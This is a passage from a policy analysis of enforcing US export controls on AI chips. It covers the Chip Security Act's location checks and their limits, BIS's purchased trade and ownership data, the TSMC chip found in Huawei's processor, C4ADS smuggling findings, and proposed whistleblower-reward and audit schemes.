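If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by 29 July 2027, propose a rule by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The requirement appears to apply to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, so it might not cover the 2,000 H100s already in Malaysia unless somebody resells them.

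Under the June text, Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and may require companies to supply the information. That record could be the most useful part of the bill, because it would give BIS a list to compare with the replies. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, and objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions are met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

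The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill in May 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. Leaders of both chambers have since agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, and the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century.

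### The sponsors' case and Nvidia's objections

The sponsors argue that China's AI industry depends on smuggled American chips and that the means of tracing them already exist. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* attributes the first argument to John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and cites the Super Micro charges. The second argument comes mainly from Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips. Reuters supports him with the example of Google, which already tracks the location of its own AI chips. But Google owns the buildings and employs the staff, so it doesn't have to worry much about an operator deceiving it.

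Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia's own representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. The announcement of 30 November makes Foster's account more believable. A company that requires customers to use a location tool for government audits can hardly claim that such a tool can't be built, though it could still doubt that the tool would stop a determined smuggler.

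Nvidia's other objection is about trust. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). China's cyber regulator had just met with the company over "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

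Tracking a chip with a timed reply doesn't require a way to disable it, and the reply reveals neither the customer's data nor an exact address. The June text states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (blocking a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The CAIS Action Fund adds that this software differs from a hidden backdoor because the chip's owner would know about it and control it.

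That answers the charge of a secret backdoor better than it answers a foreign buyer's wider worry, because the software would still send information from the buyer's servers to an American company, and the US government can compel that company to hand it over. China could also forbid its companies to install the software, which would leave the H200s that BIS has licensed for China without a location signal.

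The commercial argument is that buyers will turn to Chinese chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill with a 1998 law that put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles and encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning, but Huawei's sales were in China, where American rules already restrict the competition, so they are weak evidence of whether a cloud company in Malaysia would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a software update.

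### Silent chips and copied keys

Chips can't respond to location checks while they are packed for shipping, and smugglers usually divert them in transit, through a shell company in a third country. A rule could require each chip to respond from its declared site within, say, 45 days of shipment. That would reveal a missing delivery while the records were still recent, but the chips might already have been in China for a month by then.

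Regular checks have the same weakness, because a chip that must reply once a week could leave Malaysia the day after its reply and arrive in Shenzhen before the next was due. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, judged the ping method the most effective and economical option but noted that it detects smuggling only after it has happened, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Foster plans a stricter bill for early 2027 under which a chip would run only with a valid licence. That would be much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia and the Chinese regulator both object to.

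Some honest operators also keep their chips off the internet for security. Their data centres would need on-site audits, or a landmark that an inspector has installed and sealed inside the building.

A stolen key would defeat the test. If someone extracts the key from a chip before sending it to Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Malaysia can sign in its place and reply in 2 ms. Extracting keys from 2,000 chips one at a time with laboratory equipment would be slow and expensive, but a software flaw that exposed the key in every chip of one model would make it cheap. The sealed cases proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would make physical extraction harder, but they require new hardware, which the June text does not direct Commerce to mandate for location checks. For now, the main safeguard is to test a sample of the chips in person.

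### Remote users

A chip's response time does not depend on who is renting it, so a chip in a data centre outside China could pass every location check while a Chinese company uses it to train models. In a November 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in such data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

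Reply times would not show BIS who is using the chips. All 2,000 H100s in Malaysia might reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 3 ms while 800 of them train a model for a company in Shenzhen. That use would need a licence, because the November rule on remote access requires one at 758 H100s. To find it, BIS would have to look in the data centre's customer files and bills.

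## Buying trade, ownership and technical evidence

The reliability of the Malaysian data centre's customer files depends on the people who filled them in. A regulator that doubts the files can buy other evidence, such as company-register data, customs records, satellite images or a laboratory's examination of a chip. Buying evidence doesn't require legal power over whoever holds the original record, and BIS or the European Commission could subscribe to a customs database without alerting the company it is investigating.

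Regulators need outside evidence when records are missing, or when they are in a country that won't hand them over. They may also need it when the records are complete and agree with each other, since the records may all repeat a name that the buyer supplied. If the papers for 2,000 H100s name a Singaporean buyer, a company register entry showing that the buyer was incorporated three weeks before the order would be more useful than another matching document.

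### What the products contain

| Product | What it contains | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registers and ownership data | Directors, shareholders, addresses, subsidiaries | A link between a buyer and a restricted company | An owner hidden behind a nominee |
| Customs and shipping records | Sender, recipient, description, value, date | The route goods took between countries | Goods under a false description, or their final user |
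| Public procurement notices | Buyer, product, price, winning bidder | That a restricted buyer wanted a particular chip | Whether the chip arrived, and from where |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | A large site missing from a company's list | Which chips are inside, and who uses them |
| Chip teardowns | The chip's internal layout and markings | Who designed or manufactured it | How many exist, and how they got there |

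Ownership data are most useful for finding links that a company didn't mean to reveal. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the hypothetical example of an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" with the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. An analyst working by hand would find the match only if they thought to search for the number, whereas software can compare every number in the database. But companies write their own register entries, and if the Singaporean buyer belongs to an offshore company whose shareholders are secret, investigators may be unable to trace its ownership any further. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while exposing one may take years.

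Customs data come in two forms. Trade statistics give monthly totals for each product and pair of countries, so they can show a surge, such as the one in American chip exports to Armenia, but not who was responsible. Shipment records name the sender and recipient. AEOW/INPACT (2025), a group of open-source investigators, used export data to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, that went through Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies.

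Finding such shipments depends on the trader describing the goods honestly. The international product codes for computers don't distinguish a server with eight H100s from an ordinary one, so investigators search the written descriptions for model names, and they will miss a shipment that a smuggler has described as "computer parts".

Satellite images can reveal data centres that a developer left out of its declaration. The sharpest commercial images show objects about 30 cm across, enough to count cooling units on a roof. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres partly from such counts. Suppose a developer lists two sites and an image shows a third with 40 cooling units, each able to remove 1.5 megawatts of heat. The equipment inside can draw at most about 60 megawatts, enough for roughly 40,000 H100s and their supporting equipment. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform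 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week.

That is an upper limit, because operators install spare cooling and may take a year to fill a building. The method also works only for large sites. The Malaysian data centre's 2,000 chips would fit in part of one hall, so removing them would change nothing visible from above. None of these products would have exposed the rented cluster that the developer in the earlier example used to generate its synthetic text, because renting chips involves no shipment or construction.

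### What BIS buys

*BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis*, by the research group IAPS, lists BIS's contracts with nine vendors. It gives each contract's award number and links to USAspending, the US government's public spending database, so anyone can check the entries.

| Vendor | What BIS bought | Contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet | Company data, and some data storage | 5 | $7,071,346 |
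| Palantir | Software for combining and searching data | 1 | $4,600,200 |
| Sayari | Company ownership data | 4 | $1,747,800 |
| IHS Global (now part of S&P Global) | Trade data | 8 | $790,150 |
| Bloomberg | Two terminals and a supply-chain data feed | 3 | $417,210 |
| Thomson Reuters CLEAR | Public records and court filings | 3 | $125,047 |
| Conflict Armament Research | Records of weapons found in war zones | 1 | $120,000 |
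| Kharon | Risk profiles of companies in China | 2 | $40,000 |
| WireScreen | One day's access to Chinese company data | 1 | $25,000 |

The individual awards add up to these totals, except for IHS, whose eight contracts add up to $790,151. Awards since August 2018 total $14.9 million, and Dun & Bradstreet and Palantir account for 78% of that.

BIS's spending on these vendors has been uneven. In fiscal year 2024, it awarded them contracts worth about $6.3 million, or about 3% of its budget, including $4.3 million to Dun & Bradstreet in June and $1.5 million to Sayari in September. In fiscal 2025, it committed about $3.8 million, of which $3.5 million was for Palantir's software and very little was for new data. In the first four months of fiscal 2026, it committed another $2.1 million, about half of it for Dun & Bradstreet data.

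The 2024 Sayari contract was more than 17 times the previous year's spending, which IAPS describes as a 17-fold increase. IAPS's dates suggest that the contract covered about 18 months and that the annual increase was closer to twelvefold. The contract was still a real change, because BIS moved from buying access for a few analysts to buying bulk data that its own software can search. Sayari says its main product combines ownership information with customs data. Its announcement of a BIS contract gives the coverage as "over 200 jurisdictions" in one paragraph and "250+" in another, so a buyer should ask which jurisdictions are covered and which of them supply records of individual shipments.

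The contracts IAPS lists leave two gaps for a regulator tracing AI chips. None of the nine vendors seems to supply BIS with satellite images or chip teardowns, though BIS may get these from other agencies or through unlisted contracts. BIS also appears to have bought very little Chinese procurement data. WireScreen sells a database of it, but the only WireScreen contract on the list is a one-day trial on 7 October 2024.

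The analysis stops in January 2026, before the Sayari licence (March), the IHS subscription (August) and the Palantir contract (October) were due to end, so it doesn't show whether BIS renewed them.

### BIS's budget for 2027

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $191 million in fiscal 2024, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the agency's money. Democratic senators called this illegal, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The administration then sought an increase to $303 million for 2026, and Congress provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

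The administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's bill provides the full amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), provides $414.2 million, 76% more than in fiscal 2026. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the Senate had not passed any 2027 spending bill by late November, and agencies are funded at largely 2026 levels until 11 December.

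Another temporary funding extension looks likely. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on 3 December the Senate majority leader took a first step towards a package that would combine an extension with the annual defence bill. The defence bill is also due to include the Chip Security Act, so the package could make BIS responsible for running a location-checking system while keeping most of its budget at last year's level.

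### Whether analysts still work with web searches and spreadsheets

In late 2022, CSIS found BIS's technology in "a dreadful state". BIS staff said the main government databases for monitoring trade crashed routinely, and its analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. CSIS recommended spending about $25 million a year for five years on better technology and the analysts to use it.

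About $14 million of the $14.9 million in the IAPS list dates from after that finding, so BIS has clearly bought better tools. According to IAPS, Palantir's software can recognise when two records refer to the same company and automatically check names against sanctions lists, which is much like what CSIS wanted. But BIS has spent less with these vendors in over three years than CSIS recommended spending in one, even allowing for the staff costs in the CSIS figure. The contracts also don't show how many analysts use the software, or whether the old databases still crash. In 2026 Avellar described BIS as dependent on outdated technology, which suggests that the upgrade is unfinished.

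Better tools would also produce more leads than BIS can follow up. CSIS warned of this in 2022, when analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than the enforcement staff could inspect. BIS reports in its budget document that each enforcement agent has an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads. The 2027 request would pay for 290 new agents and 57 enforcement analysts, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. That is a sensible balance, since agents still have to conduct interviews after a database identifies a suspicious buyer.

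### The Huawei processor made by TSMC

Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export rules. In October 2024, Reuters reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for paying customers, had found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TechInsights told TSMC about the chip before publishing its findings, and TSMC told the US Commerce Department.

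In a teardown, engineers open the chip's package, photograph the silicon under a microscope and examine its layers. The layout shows whose design it is, and the dimensions and materials of its structures help identify the factory process. This evidence doesn't depend on the label or the seller's documents.

TSMC could then compare the physical chip with its own files. The chip matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC's orders and invoices may have been consistent with one another, because they would all have named Sophgo as the customer, so an auditor could have checked every one without finding Huawei's name.

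A single Huawei processor was enough to show that the records were incomplete, but not how many chips had taken the same route or who at any of the companies knew. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more and that, by Lennart Heim's estimate, it had made nearly three million chips matching the Sophgo design. That estimate depends on production information, which can't be obtained by examining a chip.

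The discovery also came late, after Chinese companies had been ordering the 910B for more than a year. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the due-diligence rule that is the source of the TPP formula in the first section. Under that rule, a chip factory has to presume that many advanced chips are restricted unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for them. BIS had learned that a customer's description of its own chip wasn't enough, but the new safeguard still relies on statements by companies, although those companies are more carefully selected.

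BIS could commission regular teardowns by buying a few Chinese AI processors on the open market each year and having a laboratory check who made the main chip and the memory. This would cost very little compared with missing three million chips.

### C4ADS and the Nvidia chips

C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and corporate data to look for three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips could reach China. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published the report on 9 September. It gets most of its funding from the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

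C4ADS studied the first route, purchases by universities and research institutes, by reading procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. Many were hidden in large orders for a range of products, and small regional resellers often handled the sales. In one case, a state-owned telecommunications institute awarded a contract that included four A100s, which the US has restricted since 2022. C4ADS used ownership data from WireScreen to link the supplier to a state-backed technology group.

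The count of 56 chips may include 12 from a tender that had not yet been awarded. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on the same contracts, lists this tender among its examples; it was from a Shanghai university, for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Excluding those 12 would leave 44 chips in awarded contracts.

On the second route, C4ADS identified 50 export shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong importer accounted for $8.7 million in a single day in March 2025, shortly before the US tightened its controls, which would be almost two-thirds of the total. Records for some of the most valuable shipments lacked weight, freight and insurance figures and listed suspiciously round import values. The blank fields might come from careless data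 entry. Chips do travel to Vietnam for testing, but that doesn't explain why an H100 would go on to Hong Kong.

The third route concerns ownership. C4ADS says that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based importer, has owners who "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports covers everything it bought from 2022 to 2025 and does not show that any chips reached China. This evidence therefore doesn't support the Tom's Hardware headline about billions' worth of chips sold to China. C4ADS counted $15.1 million on the two routes where it traced particular chips towards Chinese buyers.

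At $30,000 each, the average price in the university purchases, that would be about 500 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS therefore found less than 0.1% of the central estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its method is good for finding routes and company names for BIS to investigate, but unsuitable for measuring how much smuggling there is.

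### False matches and shared sources

An investigator who searches customs data for Suzhou Etron Technologies, one of the Chinese companies in the AEOW/INPACT study, may also find Etron Technology, a Taiwanese memory-chip designer. Chinese names are even harder to match, because different characters can have the same spelling in Latin letters and companies choose their own English names. Each Chinese company has an 18-character registration code that is much safer to match, but foreign customs records rarely include it.

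Even a low error rate produces many false matches, because most companies are honest. Suppose BIS uses software to screen 20,000 buyers, 100 of which are fronts for restricted companies. If the software flags 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 2% of the other buyers, it produces 90 correct matches and 398 false ones, so fewer than one in five flagged companies is a front. An analyst should confirm each match with a second detail, such as a director or an address, before anyone delays a shipment.

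Several reports can also repeat one database's mistakes. WireScreen's own study of more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records (Costello, 2026) described 374 companies involved in supplying the military. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) used WireScreen's database to find that 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids for contracts with military-linked buyers, and C4ADS used WireScreen for ownership data. If WireScreen has assigned a supplier to the wrong parent company, all three publications could be wrong, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. WireScreen also sells the data, so it has a commercial reason to publish striking results.

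Another gap in procurement notices is that an award doesn't show that the goods arrived, as The Wire China notes. Costello nevertheless says the data show "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. That may be true of some purchases, but Thubron points out in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that the findings don't prove every attempt succeeded.

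A confirmed purchase may not show a smuggling route. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, recorded buying two H200s for about $123,000 from a Chinese supplier, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Reuters, which found the record, couldn't establish where the chips came from, according to The Insider's *Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США*. Because BIS has been considering licences for H200 exports to China since January, the chips could have entered the country legally and then gone to a buyer the licence didn't allow. BIS would need the serial numbers to check whether that happened, and procurement notices don't usually include them.

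Bought data also arrive late. The Hong Kong shipments of March 2025 appeared in a report 18 months later. BIS could have seen them sooner through a customs subscription, but only after the chips had left. The data are better for stopping further shipments to the same importer than for recovering chips already shipped.

### Using bought data in a case

How good the evidence has to be depends on what BIS wants to do with it. A customs record that may be wrong is still a good enough reason to question an exporter or choose a site for an end-use check. BIS can also use such data to support an Entity List decision, which requires reasonable cause based on specific facts, not proof beyond reasonable doubt. In BIS's administrative penalty cases, the judge can admit any relevant evidence and decide how much weight to give it.

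A criminal court is much stricter. A vendor's printout is a copy of somebody else's records, often translated and merged with others, and the defence can object that nobody in court can vouch for it. US law allows prosecutors to use foreign business records if the person responsible for them certifies how the company kept them. A freight company might sign such a certificate, but a front company's manager almost certainly won't.

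Licence terms can restrict how investigators use vendor data even before a case reaches court. A per-seat licence, such as the one BIS has for CLEAR, typically lets named users search a database but restricts copying and sharing. BIS might then be unable to pass a record to Malaysian customs, or to show defence lawyers how the vendor matched two company names. If the subscription lapses, BIS may also lose access to the record that started the inquiry. BIS should negotiate the right to keep dated copies and give them to courts and foreign partners, and should ask the vendor to supply a witness who can explain its methods. On request, C4ADS offers the procurement documents it cites, which are more useful to an investigator than a finished profile.

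Bought records are usually most useful for finding the originals. Malaysia's trade minister said he couldn't act against data-centre tenants without the shipping manifests. His officials could use a vendor's record of a shipment from Penang to Hong Kong on a particular day to identify the right manifest. BIS could then ask the airline for its waybill and the server maker for the serial numbers. If the three records match, the prosecutor can present them in court without the vendor's copy.

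## Paying insiders, auditors and experts for evidence

A customs database can lead BIS to an original shipping manifest, but the manifest doesn't show whether the signer knew it was false. Someone inside the company may know. Evidence of that knowledge matters because exporters face criminal penalties only if they break the rules wilfully, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without it (Grunewald, 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*).

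Suppose 100 of the Malaysian data centre's 2,000 chips are missing, and its inventory lists them as away for repair. A technician who helped load them onto a lorry can say that they never went to a repair shop. She may also have a message from her manager telling her to change the inventory. That message would show that the record is false, who knew, and when. BIS could not buy it from a data vendor, because it never left the company.

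Insiders can also explain what compute was used for when company records don't show it. In the earlier example, invoices showed that a developer had rented almost 7 million A100-hours from a second cloud company, but not how it used them. An engineer who ran the jobs could say that they generated training text for the declared model, and name the folder that holds the text.

An insider can be mistaken or have a grudge. A technician, for example, may have seen one lorry delivering chips and guessed the rest. An insider's account is most useful when the regulator can use it to decide which records to request, so that the case doesn't depend on the insider's word alone.

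### What the Senate passed

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would let BIS pay people who report export violations. People of any nationality could qualify, except federal employees who report violations as part of their jobs and people on three US blacklists, including the Entity List. The Malaysian technician could therefore claim an award.

Her information would have to be new to BIS and come from her own knowledge or analysis. She would also have to volunteer it before any official asked and swear to it under penalty of perjury. If she waited until an inspector questioned her, or until a colleague had told BIS the same thing, she could lose her claim.

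Analysis can also qualify for a reward, so an outsider who works out from public data that a shipment was illegal might be eligible. IAPS estimates that whoever discovered the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor could have earned $300 million if TSMC had paid a $1 billion fine. But the Senate text rewards only individuals, so TechInsights, which found the chip, could not have claimed the reward as a company.

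The Act generally excludes compliance staff and auditors, whose job is to find violations. They can still claim an award if they reported the problem internally at least 120 days earlier, or if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". The last exception suits securities fraud better than chip smuggling.

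These exceptions also cover people who committed a crime to get their information, which IAPS thinks may be too broad. Under the current text, someone could steal documents, show them to a supervisor, wait 120 days and claim an award.

An award is between 10% and 30% of the fine that the government collects. If it collected $252 million, the amount of BIS's penalty against Applied Materials, the award would be between $25.2 million and $75.6 million. If it collected only $100 million of that penalty, the award would be between $10 million and $30 million. People who report jointly split the award equally. The Senate text sets no minimum penalty, but it says only that BIS "may" pay, so a whistleblower could meet every requirement and receive nothing.

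The text is also unclear about seized goods. It says the programme should reward information that leads to the forfeiture of property, but its award formula mentions only fines. If the technician's report helped agents seize 100 chips and nobody paid a fine, she would get nothing under the formula.

She could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though BIS could require her name before paying her. BIS would have to keep her identity confidential unless it had to disclose it to a defendant in a public case. BIS could also share her identity with foreign police, subject to whatever confidentiality assurances it considered appropriate, so she might want to know which police force would receive it before she reports.

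If her employer punished her, she could sue in a US federal court to get her job back and recover double her lost pay and her legal costs. But the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Department, so a technician fired after complaining only to her manager might have no protection. A court might also decline to apply the Act to a Malaysian employer, since US courts usually presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless it says otherwise.

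### The bill in the House

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an unofficial tracking page. The Senate's bill reached the House on 21 May. The House held it at the desk instead of sending it to a committee, according to CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

In June Tom Kean, the House sponsor, offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It fixes several of the Senate version's weaknesses:

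| Provision | Senate, May 2026 | Kean amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a qualifying whistleblower | BIS may pay | BIS must pay |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Employee who complained only to the employer | Protection unclear | Protected |
| Violations before the Act | Not mentioned | Covered if the report comes afterwards |
| Progress updates | Within 90 days, then at least every 90 days | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 days |
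| Joint reports | Equal shares | BIS decides the shares |

The amendment would also make it illegal for companies to stop people from contacting the Commerce Department. This might help an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

The Act may not become law this year. Eastland names three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence package, and the Act is not one of them. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

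### Paying for the programme

Supporters say fines would pay for the programme. Grunewald puts BIS's median annual penalties since 1996 at $13 million, adjusted for inflation. IAPS, where he works, gives a median of $29 million since fiscal 2011. Both argue that this income would get the programme started within a year or two.

The Senate text puts into the fund only the fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information. Until BIS collects the first such fine, it has to pay for the reporting website and the investigators from its ordinary budget.

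Once BIS has paid all outstanding awards, it could spend money from the fund on enforcement in general. IAPS objects that this would give the agency a financial reason to pursue unjust penalties, and proposes limiting the fund to awards and the costs of running the programme. That limit seems right, though it would leave BIS with less money to investigate violations that nobody reports.

### Lessons from the SEC's programme

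The Act is modelled on the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator. Since 2010 the SEC has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Because SEC awards are also 10–30% of penalties, Grunewald infers that whistleblowers helped secure between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. The SEC might have won some of those cases without their help, so the range doesn't measure how much money the programme added.

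In Grunewald's main example, three insiders reported that the brokerage Merrill Lynch was using customers' money for its own trading. Merrill settled for $415 million in 2016, and the SEC awarded the insiders $83 million, a fifth of the settlement. Grunewald also cites research suggesting the programme reduced false financial reporting and insider trading, but says its effect on lawbreaking is understudied.

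The Merrill award came two years after the settlement, which itself followed an investigation. Grunewald warns that few people will risk their careers for a reward that might take a decade to arrive. The Senate bill gives BIS 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open a formal investigation. But it requires only that the investigation finish in "a reasonable amount of time", and sets no deadline for paying the award.

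Large rewards also attract weak tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than half of them from two people. If BIS received 1,000 tips a year and each took two working days to assess, it would need about nine full-time analysts for assessment alone. BIS could ban people who repeatedly send tips that aren't credible, and the perjury rule should discourage some others. IAPS argues, plausibly, that insiders' tips would be better than BIS's existing leads because they come with context and evidence, but BIS would still have to read the weak tips to find the good ones.

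Some critics fear that people would stage violations to earn rewards. Grunewald replies that the conspirators would lose money, since they would pay a $10 million fine to receive an award of only $1–3 million. An employee could in theory trick an employer into breaking the rules, but Grunewald knows of no such case under other successful programmes.

The most serious difficulty is that many smugglers and their assets are outside the United States. At $30,000 each, the 100 missing chips are worth $3 million. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so the largest fine would be $6 million, and the award would be $600,000 to $1.8 million. But if the smuggler is a small reseller in Penang and the US government can collect only $50,000 from it, the award would be $5,000 to $15,000, which is probably too little for the technician to risk her job.

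The reward would be much more attractive if she could show that an American server maker had known about the diversion, because BIS could collect the whole fine. The Act is therefore better suited to exposing exporters that ignored warning signs than to catching the small firms that move the chips.

People abroad do report violations. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, and according to IAPS, an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over $390 million worth of AI servers in 2025. The Act didn't exist then, so the tipster can't have been motivated by money from BIS. Making reporting easy and safe may matter as much as the size of the reward.

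Informants can already earn money from other agencies for some export tips. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, pays for information on money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people to report there. But IAPS notes that FinCEN can pay only after the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. An informant would receive nothing for a civil penalty from BIS alone, even one of $252 million. The Justice Department also has a pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, which promotes a law firm that represents such whistleblowers.

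### Staff at AI developers

The Act covers export violations, so it wouldn't reward an engineer who reports a false training-compute figure. California and the EU offer such engineers protection but no payment.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the developer has violated SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

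The person who notices an undeclared cluster might well work in finance and so fall outside SB 53's definition. An older California law protects employees in any job who report a suspected legal violation to the government. It should cover an accountant who reports that the company passed 10²⁶ operations without publishing the required framework, but it less clearly covers one who reports only a suspicious cloud bill.

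The AI Office has had an online reporting channel since November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it anonymously, and the office can send them follow-up questions through it. EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and former staff, so it protects more people than SB 53 does. But national courts in Europe enforce it, so it offers little help to someone in the United States who is dismissed by an American employer.

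The developer in the earlier example, with a turnover of €20 billion, faced a maximum fine of €600 million for giving the Commission a false answer. An award of 10% would be €60 million, but the engineer who exposed the false answer would get nothing and might lose company shares worth millions. Some people will report anyway, but a regulator shouldn't take a lack of reports as a sign that every declaration is complete.

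### Who hires the auditor

An auditor can examine a company every year at the company's expense, even if no one has complained, whereas regulators can't choose when a whistleblower will come forward.

One proposal is for BIS to accredit private export auditors, who would count chips and check customer files at foreign data centres. The cost would be small compared with the hardware. If two auditors each charge $2,000 a day and spend five days on the Malaysian site, the bill is $20,000 plus travel, or about 0.03% of what 2,000 H100s cost. How much BIS could trust the result would depend on the terms of the audit:

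| | If the company arranges the audit | If BIS controls the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The exporter or data centre, directly | The same company, through a fee to BIS |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | BIS, at random from an accredited list |
| What the auditor may see | Whatever the contract allows | The maker's serial-number list, customer files and any rack |
| Who gets the report | The company, which may ask for changes | BIS and the company at the same time |

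An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to overlook problems. The company under audit can also offer favours, as the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. In the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Counting chips is easier than measuring smoke, so similar rules could work for BIS, although smugglers may try harder than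 factory owners to deceive an honest auditor.

The threat of losing accreditation can also deter dishonest auditors. Suppose BIS repeats 5% of audits and bans any auditor it catches approving a false count. If an auditor with 30 equally valuable clients covers for one of them, it keeps one annual fee but has an expected loss of 1.5 fees (0.05 × 30), so honesty is more profitable. With only ten clients, the expected loss is half a fee, and BIS would have to repeat more than 10% of audits to make cheating unprofitable. An auditor owned by its only client would need much closer supervision.

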